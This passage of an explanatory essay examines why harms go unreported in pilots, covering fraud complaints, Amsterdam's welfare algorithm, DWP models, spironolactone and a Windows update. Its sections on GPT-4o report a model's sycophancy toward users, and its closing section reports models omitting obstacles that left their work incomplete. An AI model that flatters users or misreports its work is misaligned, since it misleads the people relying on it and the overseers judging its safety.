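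Raval favours a broader explanation, that people who feel excluded from society see less point in complaining. Complaining to an agency takes time and often helps other consumers more than the person who complains. In the General Social Survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Raval's explanation is plausible, but he reached it partly by ruling out the alternatives and calls the evidence limited. If it is correct, advertising a complaints line will do less good than convincing people that someone will act on their complaints.

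### More complaints per person, fewer per victim

Raval's later analysis of 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018 seems to contradict all this. With other characteristics held constant, areas where everyone is Black file 43% more complaints per person than areas with no Black residents.

The two findings are compatible because the first counts complaints per victim and the second counts complaints per resident. A community can file more complaints than others, even though each victim is less likely to complain, if it has enough additional victims:

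**complaints per resident = victims per resident × complaints per victim**

The nine legal cases all involved fraud, so the fairest comparison is with complaints about fraud, which were only 7% higher in all-Black areas. Raval estimates that fraud was 161% higher there, or 2.61 times as common. If each victim there is about 0.41 times as likely to complain, complaints per resident would be 2.61 × 0.41, or about 1.07 times as high. An agency that looked only at complaints would conclude that fraud was almost equally common in both kinds of area, when it was more than twice as common in all-Black areas.

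Raval estimated the 161% using weights that correct for differences in how often victims complain. For each zip code, Raval used the nine cases to predict the number of victims per complaint from the area's characteristics, then scaled the results so that the median zip code had a weight of 1. The median weight among majority-Black zip codes was 1.97. If residents of two areas with equal populations each file 40 complaints, and the areas' weights are 1 and 1.97, the second area has probably had about twice as much fraud.

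The calculation assumes that people complain about other frauds in the same way as in these nine cases. The match between 2.61, 0.41 and 1.07 therefore follows largely from how Raval built the estimate and doesn't confirm it. Surveys that ask people whether they have been defrauded provide some independent support, because they also find higher rates among minority consumers.

An operator could use weights like these to compare groups within a pilot, but they correct only the relative number of complaints. If everyone underreports, the weighted total will still be too low. An area that files no complaints also stays at zero whatever its weight, so the corrected rule of three is more useful there. In the 5,000-person pilot that produced no complaints, halving the reporting probability from 10% to 5% would double the upper bound on the harm rate, from 1 in 167 to about 1 in 83.

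The number of complaints also varies greatly by agency. All-Black areas filed only 14% more complaints per person with the FTC than areas with no Black residents, but 273% more with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks, debt collectors and credit agencies. Much of this difference may reflect worse treatment by financial companies. Still, it would be a mistake to treat these communities as silent in general, or to apply a weight from one kind of problem to another.

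### Appeals against denials

A person who is refused something they need by an agency or insurer has a stronger reason to object than someone who has lost $40 to a fraud. An appeal can reverse the decision, while a fraud complaint may not help the person who files it. Most people still don't appeal. In the Medicare Advantage figures from Terzo's article, patients and doctors appealed about ten of every 100 denials and overturned about eight of those ten.

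These figures leave the number of wrong denials very uncertain. If the other 90 denials were all correct, 8% of the total were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 80% were. The true figure is probably in between, since patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. An insurer that counted only successful appeals would be using the lowest figure the evidence allows.

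An appeal rate also differs from the probability that someone reports harm, because some people don't appeal a denial they accept as correct. The overall rate is evidence that people leave many decisions unchallenged, but it doesn't show which patients give up, so it can't establish that people in a weak position challenge fewer decisions.

### From these settings to AI pilots

Raval identified people harmed by fraud and then checked which of them had reported it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for people harmed by an AI system. Research on AI incidents mostly starts from reports already filed, so claims about who doesn't report harm in AI pilots rely on evidence from other settings.

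Some of that evidence should apply well to AI deployments. There is little reason to think people would complain more about a $40 loss because an AI agent caused it. A person who expects to be punished for reporting a problem will probably hesitate whether the problem came from a drug or software. A parolee who finds a false statement in an officer's AI-written notes may have to raise it with the officer who approved them. That officer has far more power over the parolee than a clinic has over a paid volunteer.

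It is harder to infer that captive participants report less than other people. Volunteers in a phase I trial can leave if they accept losing some pay, and most of the fraud victims had no continuing need for the company that cheated them. Neither group is captive in the way a benefits claimant is, so their behavior doesn't test Hirschman's expectation that people with nowhere else to go will complain more. The interviews with volunteers show that some hide symptoms, but without a comparison group they don't show that paid volunteers hide more than unpaid ones would.

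The contrast between the two settings suggests that whether people report harm depends more on whether someone asks them than on who they are. Phase I volunteers can lose money by reporting a symptom, yet 63% of those in the European survey who had experienced one told staff at once. Fraud victims had much less to lose, but each of Raval's cases drew fewer than 15 complaints per 100 victims. A headache and a fraudulent charge are very different harms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the most likely reason for such a large gap is that volunteers see medical staff regularly during a trial, while fraud victims have to find an agency and contact it.

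For consumer AI agents, the second premise may be reversed. In Raval's cases, an area with twice the median income of another had about 31% more complaints per victim. If the subscribers who pay $100 or more a month for early access are richer than later users, they may also be more likely to complain. If that difference is as large as the one between Raval's areas, reports per harmed person would fall by about a quarter as the agent reached everyone else. The operator would then see fewer reports per user and might conclude that the agent had become safer, even though it was harming people just as often.

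## Pilots of welfare fraud algorithms

People who live on welfare are among the least able to leave a pilot, and an official who suspects them of fraud can delay money they need for rent. Amsterdam piloted a fraud algorithm on real applicants in 2023 and found serious faults within months, without relying on complaints.

### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to the city's investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home without warning. An investigation may also delay the payment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

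In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over caseworkers' initial screening of welfare applications. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Catching errors early could also help applicants, since people who are overpaid may have to repay the money. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

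Smart Check used 15 data points to give each application a risk score, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The data points included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates the score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see which ones raised it.

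Under the procedure in the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, a flag did not automatically lead to refusal. One employee checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

Amsterdam's model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn to do the same. The training data also contained far too many suspicious cases. The city had labelled more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but its caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' methodology for a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

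### Four ways to count wrong flags

To test whether the model was fair, the city had to choose what to compare. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the result depends on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
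| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the third measure, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes than flags on non-Dutch applicants. On three others, it looks biased against non-Dutch applicants.

The measures conflict because the two groups differed in the data. The table implies that the city considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city had flagged non-Dutch applicants only at higher scores, it could have lowered their figure from 17.7% to 13.7%. But the remaining flags would have been the stronger cases, so an even smaller share of them would have been mistakes, and the gap on the third measure would have widened. When groups differ in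 this way, narrowing one gap tends to widen another.

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This seems a sensible choice for a pilot, since the measure counts the harm to everyone the system is used on.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the data did not prevent these disparities, because other data can correlate with them.

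The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were also biased, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had needed no investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between suspicion and any trait correlated with a non-Western nationality. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

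### The objections of welfare recipients

The city had also consulted people it planned to screen, through the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer data points and to drop age. After two more meetings, the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

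The council complained before the pilot began, on behalf of people who would find it hard to object once they had applied. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional ever to agree.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants as a whole while leaving it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

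### The pilot on live applications

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports gives its dates as June to August, while the city's register lists April to July. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model was mainly meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more. It was also hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and the biases had changed direction.

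| Who or what chose the applications | Sex wrongly flagged more often | Nationality wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model, in tests | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men | Little difference |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

The model probably flagged too many applications because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, a higher share than among ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the 0.56 threshold. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

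Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it looks. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. If it did, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

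De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But he admitted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam was right to make those who claimed the system was safe prove it, because each wrong flag could delay someone's income. But when the city stopped the pilot, applicants went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

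### What the city could see without complaints

Smart Check is strong evidence against the third premise, that operators judge safety by reports and departures. The city checked whether each flag was justified and compared the results by group. In neither account of the pilot did an applicant's complaint reveal the faults.

Complaints would have been a poor way to find this fault, even if every applicant had spoken up, because only someone with the results for all the applicants could see it. A woman under needless investigation knows that officials are asking for her bank statements, but she can't tell that the model wrongly flags women 22% more often than men.

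But counting by group reveals bias only in the groups someone thinks to count. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the gap grew after the reweighting. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. A parent's complaint or a question from the Participation Council might have prompted it to look.

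Journalists could find this because Amsterdam cooperated. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its code to the city, which ran it and returned the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the city's results, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. Still, they got much more information than outsiders usually get from a welfare agency.

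The people in the pilot nevertheless bore a risk that may have been avoidable. The faults appeared when the city ran the model on new applications, and staff can check whether a flag is right even if it has no consequences for the applicant. The city would probably have learned much the same by repeating its earlier test on the 2023 applications, with caseworkers still making the real decisions.

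### Rotterdam and Robodebt

Rotterdam used a model to score people already receiving welfare, based partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists ran the test themselves and found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. Rotterdam has since suspended the model.

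The first models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam had similar faults. Amsterdam found its model's faults before they affected anyone, but Rotterdam's affected welfare recipients until outsiders investigated. None of those recipients could have reported the bias, for the same reason the woman in Amsterdam couldn't.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much cruder method. To find people it had overpaid, the welfare agency took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the agency could demand money back unless the person proved the average wrong. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so their truthful report of no income while on benefits looked false.

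The agency tried an automated version on a small group in mid-2016 and extended it nationwide within months. A small first stage offers little protection when the aim is to recover money, because a false debt looks like a saving until somebody disproves it. Anyone who worked through an example like the one above could also have seen the error without a pilot.

In 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that using averaged income to calculate debts was inconsistent with the law. Frontline staff later warned that the method was producing false debts, and by early 2017 recipients were disputing their debts in newspapers and online. The government kept using the method until late 2019 and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

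The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It blamed officials who had kept the legal problem from the cabinet while pursuing savings for their ministers. Many of the people affected spoke up, as Hirschman would have expected of people with no alternative, but the government continued the scheme. Unreported harm therefore explains little of what went wrong.

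### The UK's test on Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department said staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warned some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

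DWP began the reviews in February 2022 with seven staff and had 3,100 people working on them two years later. In 2024–25, staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed to be incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The claimants in the other 80% of cases went through a review that found nothing wrong.

DWP had expected to find errors in 24% of the claims, the same share it found in a random sample. The random sample counted errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones, so this doesn't prove that DWP's choice of claims was worse than chance. But there is a lot of room for improvement, and a model that chose better could spare many people a needless review, which is a good reason to test one.

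Judging whether it chooses fairly would require figures like those Amsterdam collected. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because a model can select a claim for review without referring it to fraud investigators.

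The best guide to how DWP measures fairness is an older model, which has screened requests for advances since May 2022. Advances are loans that new claimants can take while they wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then refused those requests. DWP counted a refusal as a correct referral.

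| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model because of its results for older people and non-UK nationals. By Amsterdam's measure, these results are worse than DWP's conclusion suggests. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were no more accurate for them, so non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred. People aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as people aged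 35 to 44.

Nationality does not appear to be an input to the model but, as in Amsterdam, leaving a characteristic out did not make the results equal. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined confidential information about the model and was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in it.

DWP's best defence is that a wrong referral does little harm. When staff approved a request that the model had referred, the median delay was one day. DWP also sends staff a random selection of low-risk requests and doesn't tell them which referrals came from the model. This discourages them from assuming the model is right, and lets the department look for fraud the model missed.

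However, if staff wrongly refuse an honest claimant, DWP's figures count that refusal as a success for the model. The department would find the mistake only by investigating further or hearing from the claimant, so the measurements do not fully replace complaints.

The pilots also depend on claimants for the data needed to check for bias. DWP could analyse only age, one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. For most of the others it relies on an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of the people the model referred gave usable answers. If people who distrust the department skip questions about their race or disability, DWP can't find out whether the model treats them worse.

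DWP tells claimants in its privacy policy that it may use AI to process their data, but claimants can't learn from this general notice whether a model picked out their own request. The staff handling the request could not tell them either, because DWP withholds that information from staff. Hiding the model's role makes the staff's judgment more independent, but also makes it harder for the claimant to recognise a fault in the model. If the new test works the same way, people under review won't know whether a model chose them.

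The public learned about these results slowly. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, ministers had earlier said they had no plans to publish the trial results, because fraudsters could use them. The department released its first detailed fairness analysis in July 2025, after repeated pressure from a parliamentary committee. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP's analyses of several other pilot tools had also found disparities. The group campaigns against such systems, but it relied on the department's own documents.

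*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the reviews, reports interviews with 22 claimants who had been through one. Interviews can reveal harms that DWP does not count, such as distress, but 22 people are too few to show how common those harms are.

A complaint can fail to reach the people who need to hear it. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts, whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly over two years. Her doctor warned the department about the effect on her. She complained several times, but DWP misplaced one complaint and ignored several requests to speak to its welfare team.

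An independent examiner twice found in her favour, and DWP has now told her that she will face no more reviews. Nothing suggests that a model selected her claim. But the complaints system lost a complaint from her even though she was persistent, so if DWP is relying on complaints to reveal any harm from its new test, it could miss some.

### AI checks on food stamps

Several US states are using AI to look for mistakes in food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). About 36 million people receive them. The federal government used to pay the full cost of the benefits, but under a new law most states where at least 6% of payments are wrong will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes what four states have done.

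| State | Stage | Results for payments | Results for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | In use before staff approve a case | 17,500 reviews in three months found $150,000 in possible errors | The state has not disclosed how often the tool is wrong |
| Nevada | In use across existing cases, at a cost of about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments in the first two months, according to the vendor | The state says the tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays |
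| West Virginia | Due to be fully running by early 2027, at a cost of nearly $900,000 | None reported | None reported |
| Florida | Lawmakers have approved $4 million | None reported | None reported |

Michigan's figures amount to less than $9 in possible errors per review. Without knowing how many flags were wrong, outsiders can't tell how many families had to answer extra questions to produce that saving. Nevada's assurance is more relevant to applicants, but it leaves out how the state looked for wrongful denials. If Nevada relied on appeals, it may have missed people who gave up.

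Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia stress that caseworkers make the decisions. Blake reports no requirement for states to tell applicants when software has flagged their case. A family that is asked for more documents could easily mistake the request for ordinary paperwork.

States have a financial reason to measure incorrect payments more carefully than wrongful refusals. The main error rate for food stamps covers overpayments and underpayments to recipients. It excludes refusals of eligible people, which officials measure separately. If ten of every 100 applicants would receive the wrong amount, and a state refuses those ten along with ten others who were entitled to benefits, its error rate falls from 10% to zero. The ten entitled applicants get nothing, and the state may avoid a penalty. As with the savings from WISeR, the figure improves whether or not the people refused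 should have been helped.

Michigan has made this kind of mistake before. Its unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. When the state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, it concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

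## Volunteers who differ from later users

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on ordinary welfare applications, so the people in its pilot probably resembled those who would have applied later. Pilots that rely on volunteers don't have this advantage, because people who choose to go first are often keener, more skilled or less vulnerable than those who follow. An operator can therefore underestimate the risk to later users even if every volunteer reports every harm.

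Suppose a system seriously harms 1 in 100 people who are vulnerable to its faults, perhaps because they are frail or inexperienced, and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. If 5% of volunteers are vulnerable, the system harms 145 volunteers per 100,000. If 30% of later users are vulnerable, it harms 370 per 100,000. An operator who uses the volunteers' rate to forecast harm to later users will underestimate it by a factor of about two and a half, even if every harmed volunteer reports the harm. If only half report it, the two errors multiply and the forecast is too low by a factor of about five.

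An operator that knows which volunteers are vulnerable can calculate a harm rate for each group and weight the rates to match the users it expects later. But a pilot of 5,000 would include only 250 vulnerable people in this example. Even if none of them came to harm, the operator could exclude only rates above 1 in 83 for that group, using the rule of three. If the operator kept vulnerable people out, as Anthropic tried to do with sensitive accounts, it would have no harm rate for them.

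Volunteers can also suffer more harm than later users, because enthusiasts use a product more. Suppose an enthusiast gives an agent 20 tasks a week and one in 1,000 goes badly wrong, while a later user gives it two tasks a week and one in 200 goes badly wrong. The enthusiast suffers twice as many failures a week, although each task is five times as risky for the later user. An operator that counted harm per person would wrongly think the agent had become safer.

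### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

In one well-documented example, a trial of spironolactone, a cheap treatment for heart failure, measured harm properly but still forecast it poorly. The drug can raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium, called hyperkalemia, can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill.

In the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), researchers gave patients with severe heart failure either spironolactone, at a target dose of 25 mg a day, or a placebo. All the patients also took a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor, another common heart drug. The researchers stopped the trial early and published the results in September 1999. Doctors had to treat nine patients for 18 months to prevent one death, according to CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a French teaching summary.

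Spironolactone cut deaths by 30%. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that severe hyperkalemia (high potassium) occurred in 14 patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on the placebo (1%), a difference small enough to be chance. A blood test detects high potassium even when the patient feels nothing, so reluctance to complain can't explain the low figure.

Doctors began prescribing the drug much more widely. In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani, Lee and colleagues (2004) examined what happened next in Ontario, Canada, by linking prescription claims to hospital records from 1994 to 2001 for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or older. The table gives their results for patients who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital with heart failure.

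| Rate per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The researchers found 560 more admissions for high potassium and 73 more deaths in hospital in 2001 than expected. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 285 to 754 admissions and 27 to 120 deaths. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in repeat admissions for heart failure, so the benefit seen in the trial did not appear in the province's figures.

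Very roughly, prescriptions rose by 115 per 1,000 patients and admissions for hyperkalemia by 8.6, or one extra admission for every 13 extra prescriptions. In RALES, only one patient in 50 on the drug had severe hyperkalemia. The measures differ, but most people would expect admissions to be rarer than severe hyperkalemia.

The Ontario study was observational, so other changes in care over those years could account for part of the rise. But spironolactone is the most likely cause of much of it, because prescriptions and harm both rose abruptly after the trial was published, and doctors already knew the drug could cause this harm.

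There are two plausible reasons the drug did more harm outside the trial. The first is that doctors gave it to different people. A US study found that prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES, and that 31% of the patients fell outside the trial's limits because their potassium was already high or blood tests showed poor kidney function. Kidney function matters a great deal here. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* studied patients with chronic kidney disease and found about 55 admissions for high potassium per 1,000 person-years among those taking the drug, compared with 19 among those not taking it.

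The second reason is that doctors watched these patients less closely. HCPLive (2006) describes research in which only two-thirds of patients on spironolactone had their potassium and kidney function tested. Stephen Siegel, a New York cardiologist, told American Medical News (2004) that care in a controlled academic setting differs from ordinary practice.

A forecast of harm after a wider release has to cover how people will actually use the product, including in ways its makers advise against. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* defends spironolactone on the grounds that high potassium often results from poor use of the drug. That defence is fair for patients who match the trial and get regular blood tests, but the forecast also has to include patients who don't.

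RALES patients had severe heart failure, unlike the healthy paid volunteers in phase I trials. They differed from many later patients mainly in kidney function, which happened to determine how dangerous this drug was. An AI company that compared its testers with later users only by age and income could miss the difference that affects risk, such as whether they double-check what an agent tells them.

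### Deleted files in the Windows 10 October 2018 update

Windows Insiders are volunteers who install early versions of Microsoft's operating system and report faults through the Feedback Hub app. In 2018 Microsoft released an update even though some Insiders had reported that it deleted their files.

Microsoft began releasing the Windows 10 October 2018 Update on October 2, offering it only to people who clicked "check for updates". It had skipped a stage of testing called Release Preview, according to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update hit by apparent data loss bug*. Microsoft stopped the release after two days, when users reported missing files.

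Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains why the update deleted some users' files. Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive or to online storage, but files already in the folder stayed in the old location unless the user moved them too. After an earlier update, some people who had moved folders complained about empty duplicates, so Microsoft wrote code to remove the duplicates. Combined with another change, that code also deleted old folders that still had files in them.

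Microsoft said users had reported data loss in one in 10,000 installations. The true rate may have been higher, since someone who saved all new work to a second drive might not notice for months that files in the old folder were missing. At the reported rate, a pilot of 5,000 people would have about a 61% chance of including nobody who lost files.

The Insiders included such people, and they reported the problem. Fortune (2018) reported that nobody had flagged it because it seemed to affect only a few users. Insiders could vote for each other's reports, and the Feedback Hub was supposed to group similar reports and add up their votes. But the Microsoft watcher Rafael Rivera, quoted in MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle*, found many reports of data loss with few votes, which the app had failed to group, so "they got buried in the noise".

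Ranking by votes tends to place rare faults low, however severe they are, because the number of votes depends mainly on how many people have the problem. Suppose 100,000 testers install an update that deletes files for ten of them and puts an ugly icon on the screens of 50,000. If half of those who lost files vote, but only 1% of those with the icon do, the deletion gets five votes and the icon gets 500. The icon ranks far higher even though people who lost files are 50 times as likely to vote. Poor grouping of duplicate reports makes this worse by splitting the five votes among them.

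Microsoft responded by letting testers rate a problem's severity from one to ten, which it expected would help it monitor the most serious faults "even when feedback volume is low". If Microsoft simply multiplied votes by severity, the deletion in the example would score at most 50 and the icon at least 500, so the icon would still come first. The scale helps only if somebody reads the most severe reports regardless of their votes. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* adds that many testers will probably exaggerate their ratings.

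Windows Central also gives a different explanation for the failure, based on unnamed sources. For two years, a few testers a month had reported that an update had deleted their files, when Windows had logged them into a temporary account and their files were safe. Microsoft had added a message explaining this. When the real deletions began, engineers saw the reports but assumed they were about the old problem. If so, a severity rating would have changed little, because the engineers already knew people were reporting lost files and needed to ask them a question or two to tell the new problem from the old one.

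Both explanations could be partly right. According to Softpedia, a tester had also reported a second fault before the release, and Microsoft missed that report too. When Windows copied files out of a compressed folder, it overwrote existing files without asking. A mix-up over temporary accounts can't explain the second missed report, so the company probably had a wider problem handling reports.

The staged release did limit the damage. Microsoft sent a corrected version to Insiders on October 9 and resumed the public release on November 13, after checking feedback and automatic diagnostic data from millions of devices. Microsoft's *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) reports that the company found no further evidence of data loss. Microsoft offered free help to people who had lost files but couldn't guarantee that it would recover them. People who had clicked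 "check for updates" may not have realised that this put them in the first group.

### How approval passed for safety in GPT-4o

The Insiders who lost files knew that something had gone wrong, but users of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o often didn't realize there was a problem and told OpenAI that they liked it. OpenAI had given the update to a small share of its ordinary users in an A/B test, not to volunteers, so a more representative group would not have solved the problem.

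None of the pre-launch checks OpenAI describes measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

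That left the A/B test, whose ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side preferences measure approval more than safety. A user who gets warm encouragement for a rash plan may approve of the answer at first and discover the harm weeks later, when the test is over.

Averages also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 54% of users prefer the new version to the old one, but the new version gives dangerous encouragement to 1% of users, all of them among that 54%. Even if they all noticed the danger and switched to preferring the old version, 53% of users would still prefer the new one.

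OpenAI thinks several changes, including new training on users' ratings, combined to cause the fault. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The expert testers had the best chance of stopping the launch, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. But some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The decision to launch was probably harder at the time than it looks now, because OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease against good figures. OpenAI's account doesn't cover how often experts had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless, which we would need to know to judge how much weight such unease deserves.

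After the full release, OpenAI monitored the model for two days. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. The full rollback took longer because the company wanted to avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

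OpenAI then made problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, a reason to block a launch. It committed to acting on expert judgment even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and explain known limitations when it announces an update.

These changes address the actual mistake better than a larger A/B test would have. The planned opt-in "alpha" phase is a less convincing safeguard. Its testers may describe faults more clearly than other users do, but someone in distress seems unlikely to sign up. That gap matters because OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people now rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

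### Obstacles that users never hear about

An AI agent can also make harm harder to notice by leaving things out when it reports on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

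Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise ten contracts and it can't open one of them. If the agent says so, the user can find the missing file. If it presents a summary of the other nine as complete, the user has to discover the gap alone. The omission lowers the chance of noticing in the formula for expected reports.

The effect can be large. In this example with invented figures, an old and a new version each leave 1,000 jobs incomplete because of an obstacle. A user who isn't told has a 10% chance of finding out, and 10% of those who know report the problem to the operator.

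| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of obstacles the agent mentions | 90% | 60% |
| Users who know their work is incomplete | 910 | 640 |
| Users who rely on incomplete work unawares | 90 | 360 |
| Expected reports | 91 | 64 |

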